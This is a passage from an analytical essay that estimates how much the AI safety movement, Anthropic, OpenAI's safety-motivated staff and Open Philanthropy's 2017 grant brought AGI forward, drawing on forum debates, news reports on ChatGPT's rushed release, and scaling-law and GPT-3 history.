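These shares include indirect effects, such as money that Google and Microsoft spent because of OpenAI, but exclude work that others would have done if the movement had not. If others would have done half of the movement's work at the same time, a five-year shift means the movement was responsible for two-fifths of all progress since 2010. Somebody who attributes most of the boom after ChatGPT to OpenAI, and OpenAI to the movement, could believe that. A forty-year shift requires the movement to have been responsible for two-thirds of all progress, even if others would have done none of its work. That is very hard to believe, because Hinton and his colleagues were already working in the field and Google's researchers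 invented the transformer.

The mean of five years and the 3 per cent chance of more than ten may or may not conflict, depending on the distributions behind them. Under an exponential distribution, where larger shifts are steadily less likely, a 3 per cent chance of exceeding a decade implies a mean of just under three years and a median of about two. A mean of five years would imply a 14 per cent chance of exceeding a decade. But if every shift between zero and ten years is equally likely and longer ones are impossible, the mean is also five years.

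The 3 per cent is much harder to reconcile with a mean of ten years, which the same commenter called "quite extreme". If the other 97 per cent of cases averaged four years, the remaining 3 per cent would have to average about two hundred years to raise the mean to ten. Anyone who believes the mean shift is ten years or more must therefore think shifts that large are fairly likely.

People who had ten to forty years in mind may have confused the effect of the labs with their own surprise at how fast AI was advancing. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalls that as late as 2020 Open Philanthropy's position centred on a report by Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, with a median of about thirty years until AGI. Someone who believed that and later came to expect AGI by 2030 would have moved their estimate twenty years earlier, and might have blamed the labs for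 all twenty. But DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when Cotra made the forecast. Most of the revision would come from having overestimated how hard AGI is to build, and that error would presumably have been just as large without the labs.

Another participant saw no argument for a speedup of more than about five years unless hardware progress stopped. They argued that computing power would eventually become so cheap that somebody would try "the AI stuff that is happening today" within a decade. For example, if computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a training run that costs $5 million today would cost about $300,000 in ten years. A university laboratory or a wealthy enthusiast might spend that much out of curiosity, without the bold plan a company needs to justify spending $5 million.

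The argument puts a limit on how long the world would have waited for somebody to attempt something like the models of 2023. The average wait would be shorter than that limit. If the attempt was equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, the average wait is five years, which may be why a limit of a decade seemed to support a figure of about five years. The argument also covers only the first attempt. The shift in the date of AGI depends too on whether a world without the three labs would then advance at the same speed as ours.

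### The argument for less than four years

The longest comment addresses that question. Its author had heard that Habryka's "quite large" effect might mean more than a decade, and wrote to him to find out how he could have reached such a number. The comment reconstructs his reasoning in four steps:

1. People worried about AGI give companies such as DeepMind an early start.
2. These companies aim explicitly at AGI, while others solve narrow tasks for small commercial gains.
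3. Their ambition makes certain kinds of spending respectable, such as paying millions of dollars to train a general model, which would otherwise look like chasing science fiction.
4. The resulting demand for better algorithms and chips arrives earlier than it would have, so the algorithms and chips improve earlier too.

The reconstruction is a fairly convincing account of how a small movement could influence a large industry. DeepMind and OpenAI at first raised tiny sums by the standards of Google or Microsoft, so their main effect was probably to show others that large general models were worth paying for.

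But the commenter thought that all of this had much more effect on when the work began than on when it would end. "Boring" commercial applications would eventually have set off the same process. Video games would still have paid for powerful graphics chips, and 2023 would still have had a consumer card like Nvidia's RTX 4090, though probably with fewer circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic. As such cards improved, more people could have afforded to experiment with larger models, until one of them got a striking result and persuaded an investor. The commenter had done "somewhat fringe AI stuff" for fun before turning to safety research, and expected that they and many others would have noticed the opportunity.

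A world that started late would then advance faster than ours did, because it would already have better chips. The commenter thought that several different designs could have performed about as well as the transformer, and that researchers had mostly tried things at random or used designs that new hardware made practical. In the commenter's view, the late world would take as long as ours only if most progress came instead from a long sequence of ideas, each depending on the one before, because more computing power would not let researchers skip any of them.

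The commenter concluded that even if the movement had given our world a ten-year head start, the other world would reach AGI less than four years after us. That would allow time for one or two more generations of hardware and for the engineering that has to be done in sequence. The commenter also doubted that our head start was a full ten years.

The other world starts ten years late, so it has to recover more than six years to finish less than four years behind. If our world takes twenty years to reach AGI, the other has to do it in under fourteen. That seems possible with chips that are ten years better, but nothing in the comment shows why it should recover six years instead of three. The 48-month figure is a judgement about how much engineering can be rushed. The argument against a shift of more than ten years is stronger, because the other world would have to advance more slowly than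 ours did, despite its better hardware.

The graphics card is only a partial answer. With one RTX 4090, a researcher could train a small language model and perhaps notice that larger ones work better, but the largest models need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Much of that equipment improved because AI companies were buying it. Without those customers, it might have taken several years after a successful experiment on a gaming card to build the equipment for larger models. The extra generations of hardware in the comment account for some of this delay, but the comment includes no estimate of how long the building would take.

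The claim that there were many routes to transformer-like performance is also hard to test, because once one design worked well, almost everyone adopted it and few people had much reason to perfect the others. But the transformer itself didn't depend on the safety-motivated labs. Its inventors worked at Google outside DeepMind, and they were trying to improve machine translation, the sort of boring application that the comment describes. OpenAI's contribution was to train much larger versions on general text. Much of the difference between the low and high estimates comes from different assumptions about whether somebody else would have done that in two years or in eight.

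The same commenter briefly allows that the shift might be negative, meaning that the movement delayed AGI. The commenter gave up experimenting with AI to work on safety, and others presumably did the same or never went into AI at all. A net estimate would have to subtract these people from those the movement drew into capabilities work, but nobody in the discussion tried to count either group. The movement's part in founding three of the leading companies makes a net delay unlikely, but estimates that count only the people it drew in will be somewhat too high.

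### Whether a few years was a high price

Some participants cared about the size of the shift mainly as something to weigh against what the movement had achieved. The one who was surprised by the five-year figure would not have given up the entire history of LessWrong for five more years before AGI, and guessed that without the forum people would have put about a hundredth as much direct effort into the problem. The participant who wrote the longest comment expected a world without the movement to be even less concerned with safety. On that view, humanity had lost a few years but gained several leading labs that at least claim to take the danger seriously, and it was hard to be confident that this left humanity worse off. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* similarly objects to blaming Yudkowsky or the effective altruists for starting AI development, because acceleration was only part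 of what the labs did.

Cowen, in Marginal Revolution, doubted that safety work could have grown as it did without the faster progress in AI. He argued that without progress in AI there will be no real interest in paying for safety. If he is right, a delay in AGI would also have delayed much of the hundredfold increase in safety effort, and the movement deserves less credit for the increase and less blame for the lost years.

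Habryka would still have preferred a world in which none of the three labs existed. He thought Anthropic's plan was to do a great deal of capabilities research so that it would be among those making decisions when AI becomes dangerous, and then to behave better than the others. He didn't consider this hopeless, but he thought it depended on trusting the company's leaders, and two months after the collapse of FTX he wrote that he was only slightly better able to distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he thought, the movement's support for Anthropic had only added another competitor to an arms race.

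## Anthropic's first products: an estimate of three to five months

A few months after Habryka complained about Anthropic's part in an arms race, another critic guessed that the company's existence had brought AGI three to five months closer in only nine months. The guess appeared in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought the figure was too high and explained why.

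Karnofsky's playbook recommends alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), safety standards, better information security and, more controversially, a "successful, careful AI lab". Such a lab would roughly keep up with its competitors but worry more about alignment than they do. It could fund safety research, set an example in governance and security, and give worried researchers experience and standing. Karnofsky argued that it need not speed up AI much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than other labs already had. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's co-founder and president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he warned that this might affect his views.

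The critic thought that a careful lab at the frontier puts pressure on whoever is leading. Karnofsky first answered that in a field with many players the leader would feel that pressure anyway. The critic replied that there were hardly any other players. In mid-2023 nobody else had deployed models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have relied on ChatGPT for longer, and then on GPT-4 without hurrying to add plugins, which connect the chatbot to outside services, or a code interpreter, which lets it run programs. The critic added that OpenAI would now have to respond to the latest version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel.

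The critic estimated that Anthropic had shortened the time to AGI by three to five months, mostly because the critic believed OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The critic also credited Anthropic with about two significant features that the industry would otherwise have lacked. The critic described these numbers as vague, and expected the number of lost months to grow as AI began to speed up its own development.

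### Did Anthropic hasten the releases?

Journalists have since confirmed much of what the critic believed about ChatGPT. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose gave an early account in February 2023, which Picciano reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). OpenAI's staff had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, which they planned to release with a few chatbots early the next year. In mid-November an executive told them to put out a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. According to Roose's sources, some executives feared that rival companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots first, and also thought that an early release would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4.

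Roose did not name the rivals, but Reuters did in June 2026, in a story The Star published as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November and immediately ordered a competing product. OpenAI already had two suitable projects, a "super-assistant" and a chat interface that Schulman was developing separately. Its officials had at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

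ChatGPT therefore seems to have arrived about three and a half months early. The two accounts agree on the two-week deadline and the original plan, but both rely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. Officials had also only considered a March launch, so it might have slipped.

It is harder to know whether fear of another competitor would have led OpenAI to the same decision. Google had a capable chatbot that it had not released. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, which flopped, and had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI also wanted feedback, a reason to launch that did not depend on Anthropic. If OpenAI might have launched a chatbot before March even without the rumour, Anthropic's expected effect on the release date was less than three and a half months.

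The critic's belief about GPT-4 has much weaker support. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 before anyone there heard the rumour, and released it that March. Competition from Anthropic may have affected the final weeks of preparation, but neither Roose nor Reuters reported that it changed the release date, and the critic offered no evidence that it did.

### From a release date to the date of AGI

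Karnofsky's main objection was that it is "a big leap" from a product arriving some months early to AGI arriving the same number of months early. He thought this was fairly clear from other technologies, where moving a product's release by a few months would often have made little difference to later breakthroughs. In his replies he considered only ChatGPT and assumed that GPT-4 would have come out on the same day either way. Later reporting suggests this assumption was reasonable.

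Karnofsky argued that research would have continued if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT back until March. The underlying model already existed, and so did GPT-4. A lot of new money and people entered the field after the release, but he expected most of the progress in those few months to come from companies that were already active and rich enough to work at nearly full speed. This is convincing for such a short period, because someone who decided in December to start an AI company would probably not have trained an important model by March. The release may have slowed OpenAI's research slightly at first. Roose reported that ChatGPT kept running out of processing power and probably cost millions of dollars a week to run, and some of the chips it used might otherwise have been available for experiments.

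The effect on investment depends on what investors were responding to. Karnofsky thought ChatGPT may have created as much excitement as the field could absorb, after which money and talent arrived as fast as they could. In that case, an earlier release starts the inflow earlier, and the critic is largely right. Or investment may depend on how capable the best visible AI is. Investors would then soon have caught up, because GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable in March without ChatGPT before it. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was in between. He thought that revenue mattered a great deal, and that image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investors at the time.

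The events of that winter fit the first possibility better than he allowed. Before GPT-4 was public, Google declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT and sped up work on many of its AI products, and OpenAI reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. But this shows only that investors and rivals reacted quickly to ChatGPT. They would presumably have reacted just as quickly to GPT-4, and the difference between the two histories would still have been a few months of extra spending.

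Karnofsky also counted as a benefit that ChatGPT's release got policymakers' attention sooner. He suspected that policymakers depend even more than researchers do on how much time has passed since the public took notice. They did notice quickly. Altman flew to Washington to meet lawmakers in late January 2023, and two people told Roose that Altman worried about too much hype provoking a regulatory backlash. This earlier attention offsets some of the harm only if it leads to rules that slow research, and Karnofsky didn't estimate by how much.

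*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a later discussion of a different release, supports his general point. It supposes that OpenAI releases its next model three months early to answer a competitor. The new model has to be better than the competitor's, so OpenAI would more likely cut safety testing or product development than training. Competition of this kind could make a release more dangerous without bringing AGI any closer, and counting the three months as a timeline shift would misdescribe the harm.

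### A floor or a ceiling

The critic accepted that a release date and the date of AGI are different things, but argued that better AI speeds up AI research and that early success brings in investment, chip orders and talented people sooner. The critic therefore regarded the number of months by which a product came early as a lower bound on the timeline shift. Karnofsky did not see how the shift could be larger than that number. He thought nearly everything the critic listed would happen before AGI anyway, so moving it all forward by three months should move AGI forward by three months at most.

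Karnofsky's argument is stronger, at least on compounding. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and that a release puts the whole field three months ahead. On any given date, the field then has about 19 per cent more capability than it would have without the release, and the absolute gap keeps growing. But the field reaches each level of capability, including AGI, exactly three months early. The same holds if progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, because without the release the same acceleration would begin three months later and proceed just as fast.

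The shift in AGI's arrival would usually be smaller than three months, because a product release doesn't bring forward everything else in the field, such as chip factories already under construction or training runs already scheduled. If GPT-4 would have drawn in the same money anyway, ChatGPT's fifteen-week head start brought AGI forward by only about two days, by the rule that connects Christiano's figures.

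The shift could exceed the number of months only if the release changed something that would otherwise never have changed. If competition between OpenAI and Google became permanently fiercer and made research 5 per cent faster, a decade's worth of work would take about nine and a half years, and AGI would arrive nearly six months early. The critic may have meant something like this by calling ChatGPT "a massive game changer". But the same competition would probably have begun anyway in March 2023, when OpenAI released a much better model.

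Karnofsky and the critic also considered different counterfactuals. Karnofsky's ceiling applies to the early release of one product. The critic was asking about Anthropic's existence, and the ceiling does not limit how much closer a company can bring AGI by continuing to compete after the release. Still, the critic said that the estimate came mostly from the two releases, and only ChatGPT's release date seems to have changed. On that basis, the shift was probably well under three and a half months and may have been only a few days.

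### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

According to Anthropic's later account, it trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it from the public to do safety research instead. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, praised this decision in a paper she co-wrote in 2023. She thought Anthropic had avoided adding to the hype around AI by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have prompted.

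Her praise and the critic's complaint are compatible because they rest on different baselines. She compares Anthropic's actual conduct with a launch of Claude in the spring of 2022, and on that baseline Anthropic delayed the chatbot boom by perhaps half a year. The critic's baseline is a world without Anthropic. Relative to that world, Anthropic hastened the boom by up to three and a half months, because it had a chatbot and OpenAI heard a rumour that its release was near. The chatbot did exist, but Anthropic was not about to release it.

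In November 2022 Anthropic had not released a chatbot, but it still caused OpenAI to rush. This weakens the case for Karnofsky's playbook, in which a careful lab avoids speeding up AI by releasing nothing more advanced than its rivals have. Such restraint works only if competitors expect it to last, and Anthropic had made no public promise that OpenAI could rely on.

People disagree about what Anthropic said privately. The fullest discussion was in March 2024 under *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, after the company announced models that beat the original GPT-4 on most common tests. Moskovitz, one of its early investors, had got the impression from Dario Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier. Gwern reported a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, weeks before the rumour reached Altman. As Gwern understood the policy,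 Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but offer the public only the second best, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up. An Anthropic employee had got no such impression before joining, and remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about when to release things and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work.

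Anthropic's behaviour matched Gwern's version for some time. Claude 2, released in 2023, was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Claude 3 is a borderline case, since a newer version of GPT-4 beat it on every test with scores for both. One participant concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, and had changed its mind in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had already started the race. Others pointed to a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025–26 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can be far ahead in its laboratory without selling its best model. But investors who paid for such a lead would probably have expected it to reach products eventually.

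The critic's mechanism doesn't require a breakthrough from Anthropic, because even a slightly better product can put pressure on a rival. Another participant in the same discussion planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude 3, and imagined OpenAI's managers telling their staff to move faster before too many customers did the same.

### Could the effect continue at that rate?

A speed-up of three to five months over nine months is a rate of 4 to 6.7 months a year. The critic did not extrapolate it, but doing so shows how large the original claim was. If the world would have needed twelve to fourteen months without Anthropic to make the progress it made in nine, Anthropic accounted for 25 to 36 per cent of all AI progress in that period, after allowing for what others would have done instead. An estimate of five years for the entire movement requires a share of only 20 per cent. Anthropic had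 no product on general sale for most of those nine months, so nearly all of its share would have had to come from the reactions of OpenAI and others.

If the rate had held until the end of 2026, the total would be roughly 17 to 28 months. At that point, a world without Anthropic would have only the models that ours had sometime between the summer of 2024 and the summer of 2025. This would require OpenAI and Google to have progressed that much more slowly because they had one fewer competitor.

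Karnofsky expected the effect to shrink. He wrote that in mid-2022 he had taken a considerably more negative view of careful labs because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By the time he published the playbook, ChatGPT was already out, and a further push seemed to matter much less. He thought the harm had continued to fall since then, though he remained ambivalent. This is a large concession to the critic, since what Karnofsky had feared in mid-2022 happened that November. It is a good reason for somebody deciding in 2023 whether to help Anthropic to worry less, but it doesn't reduce an estimate of the harm already done.

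Later competition mostly supports his view. The critic's argument depended on there being very few companies at the frontier, and by the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the race to musical chairs. When several companies can match a breakthrough within months, removing any one of them takes less pressure off the others. For much of the period Anthropic was also following OpenAI. Around late 2024, according to Reuters' sources in a story carried by Inside Retail, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic influenced OpenAI again in late 2025, when it released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own.

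A more recent critic, less friendly to Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that it does, "at least a little", and that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened timelines significantly. The critic thinks that few AI companies are true frontier labs, so Anthropic still pushes OpenAI to release things with less care. But Anthropic seems to have given away little through its research. The critic knew of no important leak from Anthropic about reasoning models before OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had revealed the idea. The critic worries more that Anthropic's open pursuit of AI that improves itself will draw other companies and governments into a more hostile race, which could be very harmful even if it did not change the date of AGI. Separately, Anthropic's faster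 research in 2026 could have a larger direct effect on timelines.

AI labs still face pressure to answer rivals' releases. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had recently called on the whole industry to slow down.

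## Safety-motivated staff at OpenAI: an estimate of six months to three years

On 5 July 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that people with effective-altruist or longtermist motives had brought AGI six months to three years closer by working at OpenAI. (Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future.) He tended to think the effect was larger than other people he talked to did. That afternoon Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, had asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what would have happened if safety-minded funders had not backed the three labs. Greenblatt mentioned the staff only to explain why he thought the funding mattered so little, and he gave his estimate in one sentence, without a calculation.

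The estimate is for a scenario in which OpenAI had the same funding but not its safety-motivated staff. Greenblatt did not specify who would have filled their jobs. Nick Laing, who was arguing with him, was surprised that having effective altruists at OpenAI instead of other people could matter so much. For their absence to have delayed AGI by years, they must have been exceptionally hard to replace, or must have pushed the company into something it would otherwise have tried much later.

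### What the $30 million bought

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that before the March 2017 grant, OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. The foundation responded with a larger proposal of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He would oversee safety and governance with one other board member and visit about once a week. The foundation got no equity, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

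The grant money probably did little to bring AGI closer. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". This is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had already been running for fifteen months when it received the grant. The commenter thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. In that case, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's commercialization.

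A critic in the same discussion replied that research is a gamble and the grant paid for more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a company like Microsoft. OpenAI would then have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success with $100 million and a 73 per cent chance with $130 million. These totals are realistic, because OpenAI later disclosed that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion its donors had pledged, another $30 million would have made practically no difference. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, objected that investors also pay for smaller milestones, so a lab without a breakthrough might still carry on after raising less money on worse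 terms.

OpenAI may have valued the foundation's approval more than its money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting endorsement as a safety venture instead. Greenblatt thought the grant's main possible harm was that this endorsement could have led effective altruists to work at OpenAI. The foundation had also hoped to improve career options for people who wanted to do safety research. But Greenblatt cautioned that the grant was not responsible for most of these people joining OpenAI or staying. If it accounted for a tenth of their combined effect, his range would imply that it shifted the arrival of AGI by between eighteen days and three and a half months.

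That is still much more than he attributed to the money, because he thought the labour was worth far more than $30 million in total. Computing power costs much more than salaries when training a large model, but salaries understate how hard it is to find people who can train one. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier's 2022 study for the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that computing power for a model like GPT-3 cost about sixteen times as much as the team's salaries, although the ratio could be anywhere from three to eighty-one. Somebody also has to persuade the company to pay for the computing power. Cottier thought OpenAI's willingness to spend was probably the main reason it reached GPT-3's scale before Google, which had the resources to do the same.

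### A small speed-up for more work on safety

Laing feared that even a 0.001 per cent contribution to the race could make the grant strongly harmful. Greenblatt answered that if the grant had sped up the race by that much (less than two hours over twenty years) but made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, it would be "an amazingly good trade". He added that the conclusion depended on the exact numbers and that he thought the real speed-up was far larger. Laing liked the argument but guessed that a speed-up of 0.1 per cent, or about a week in twenty years, would do more harm than the extra focus did good. He was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could have changed his mind.

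Their disagreement depends on how much of the world's useful alignment work OpenAI does. If it does a fifth, 5 per cent more work there adds 1 per cent to the world's total. If the work proceeds at a constant rate, losing 1 per cent of the time before AGI would cancel that gain. Over twenty years, that is about ten weeks. Laing's break-even of one week would imply that OpenAI does only about 2 per cent of the useful work, which fits his doubts about how much alignment-focused staff can achieve at a company whose main business is capabilities. The true break-even is probably below ten weeks, because more people work on safety as AGI approaches, and a speed-up removes the weeks when the most safety work would be done.

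On these assumptions, the grant could be good or bad. The extra safety work would justify bringing AGI forward by eighteen days, but not by three and a half months. Laing drew the less favourable conclusion, and he would consider the grant even more harmful if staff had sped up AGI by as much as Greenblatt thought.

Another participant thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment over the next four years. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, while the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be about 0.06 per cent of its 2027 supply. OpenAI dissolved the team meant to use the promised computing power in May 2024.

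Karnofsky was more guarded about the grant than Greenblatt, who thought it was quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been harmful overall, but considered the grant a separate question because it had given the foundation a part in the company's early decisions. He apparently spoke before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so before the reaction to ChatGPT, since he still counted Bankman-Fried among the billionaires trying to do as much good as possible.

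The influence the grant bought did not last. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife had helped start Anthropic. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, had joined the board by November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes.

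### Who built GPT-2 and GPT-3

In September 2025, Remmelt listed what the safety-minded staff had done to speed up AI, which Greenblatt had not done, in a long essay about the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He called them "moderate accelerationists", and told readers who disliked the label that it described the effect of their actions rather than their intentions. He accused them of scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then publishing enough for rivals to follow. He guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles. He conceded that the essay was not a balanced analysis, and that it was wrong to imply that the safety community had developed GPT alone, because Sutskever officially directed the scaling work.

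Remmelt relied heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Alec Radford, who was not known for safety work, built the first GPT. According to Hao, Amodei became interested in it because his safety team wanted to train AI on human preferences and needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about them. He and Radford then worked together on GPT-2. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when other researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported him.

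GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop about GPT-3. That is 117 times as many parameters and 14 times as much text. Remmelt's figures of 1,000 and 100 times are roughly right only if the comparison starts with the first GPT.

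OpenAI had some evidence that the gamble would pay off. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and training, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N in a regular way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

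where N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's should cut it by about 30 per cent, provided that the amount of text does not hold the larger model back. The shape of the network hardly mattered within broad limits. A company could therefore estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it, although the formula predicts only the loss and not which new abilities will appear. It also told readers outside OpenAI that most of any extra computing power should go into larger models.

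Four of the paper's ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei) later co-founded Anthropic. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei provided guidance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced GPT-3 and listed who did what. Few-shot learning is the ability to pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. The table combines the most relevant credits from both papers.

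| Work | People credited | Later Anthropic co-founders |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the scaling-laws research | Kaplan, McCandlish | Both |
| Building GPT-3's models and training systems | Brown, Mann, Dhariwal, Amodei, Ryder, Ziegler, Wu | Brown, Mann, Amodei |
| Running the main training experiments | Brown, Amodei, Mann, Ryder | Brown, Amodei, Mann |
| Collecting and cleaning the text | Mann, Radford | Mann |
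| First showing few-shot learning | Radford | None |
| Early advocacy of scaling | Sutskever | None |

The credits support Remmelt's claim that Anthropic's founders were central to GPT-3. They also show how much Radford and Sutskever contributed, and both would have remained at OpenAI in Greenblatt's counterfactual. Joining Anthropic later is an imperfect sign of motive, since others on the list may also have worried about AGI and some of the founders may have been just as interested in the science. But it is hard to name anyone else who would have argued for the ten thousand chips as early and as stubbornly as Amodei did. The most likely person is Sutskever, who already believed in scaling and had more authority.

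### Would other companies have scaled up anyway?

Google trained T5 on some 750 gigabytes of web text in 2019, more than OpenAI would use for GPT-3, so Remmelt's argument that no other company was ready to train language models on that much text is too strong. By Cottier's figures, Google's chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, used about a third as much computing power as GPT-3. Nvidia had built a model with 8 billion parameters by September 2019, but based it closely on GPT-2, so its progress was not independent of OpenAI's.

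Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived eleven months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90 per cent interval of five to seventeen months. His central figure is a weighted average, 10.9 months before rounding, of three estimates. Extrapolating the average trend in training compute gave an arrival date of June 2022, twenty-five months after the actual date, and he weighted this at 30 per cent. Adjusting for the largest models usually being well above the average reduced the gap to two months, which he weighted at 50 per cent. He gave the remaining 20 per cent to the view of a researcher who had trained large models at a safety lab, and who thought that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year early.

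Much of that comes from the first method, which Cottier thought probably gave too late a date because it predicts an average system rather than the most expensive one. The other two methods average about five months. The estimate concerns when people would have expected a model of that size, which is not quite the same as when somebody would have built one. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its results, another developer would have taken about six months to match GPT-3, with a range of one to eighteen months. He also guessed that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at both Google and DeepMind by six months, with the same range.

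DeepMind was the quickest to follow OpenAI. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, it had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up soon after he arrived in October 2019, although GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". That early start may have depended on OpenAI's safety-minded staff, so it is uncertain evidence that DeepMind would have got there anyway. Irving had just come from OpenAI's safety team, and Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. Without those staff, including Irving, DeepMind might have started later, and six months could be too low an estimate for this counterfactual.

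Hao gives another reason to expect a longer delay. She concluded that no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, saw GPT-3 and urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to match GPT-3 but might not have made it a priority. Still, Cottier counted nine other models comparable to GPT-3 by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, including some from Google and DeepMind. Companies were therefore already willing to spend millions on large models, even if not yet billions. It is unclear how many would have done so without GPT-3 to copy, since all nine models came after it.

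In a reply to Remmelt's essay, one defender of safety work at the labs conceded that releasing GPT-3 had clearly accelerated timelines and had no direct safety benefit. The defender still thought it was better for GPT-3 to arrive early, partly because progress would have been faster if it had started later, on better chips.

The same staff also delayed some releases. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and that it waited partly out of concern about misuse. According to Remmelt, Jack Clark, another future co-founder of Anthropic, delayed the release of GPT-2's code by about nine months. These delays slowed imitators rather than OpenAI, but a fair estimate of how much the staff shortened the time to AGI should still subtract something for the delays.

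### What six months or three years would require

As with ChatGPT's early release, the rest of the field would probably have made up part of GPT-3's lead before AGI. The table shows how much the timeline shifts for several possible leads, depending on how much of each lead lasts until AGI.

| How early models like GPT-3 came | All of the lead lasts | Half lasts | A quarter lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
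| 5 months | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |
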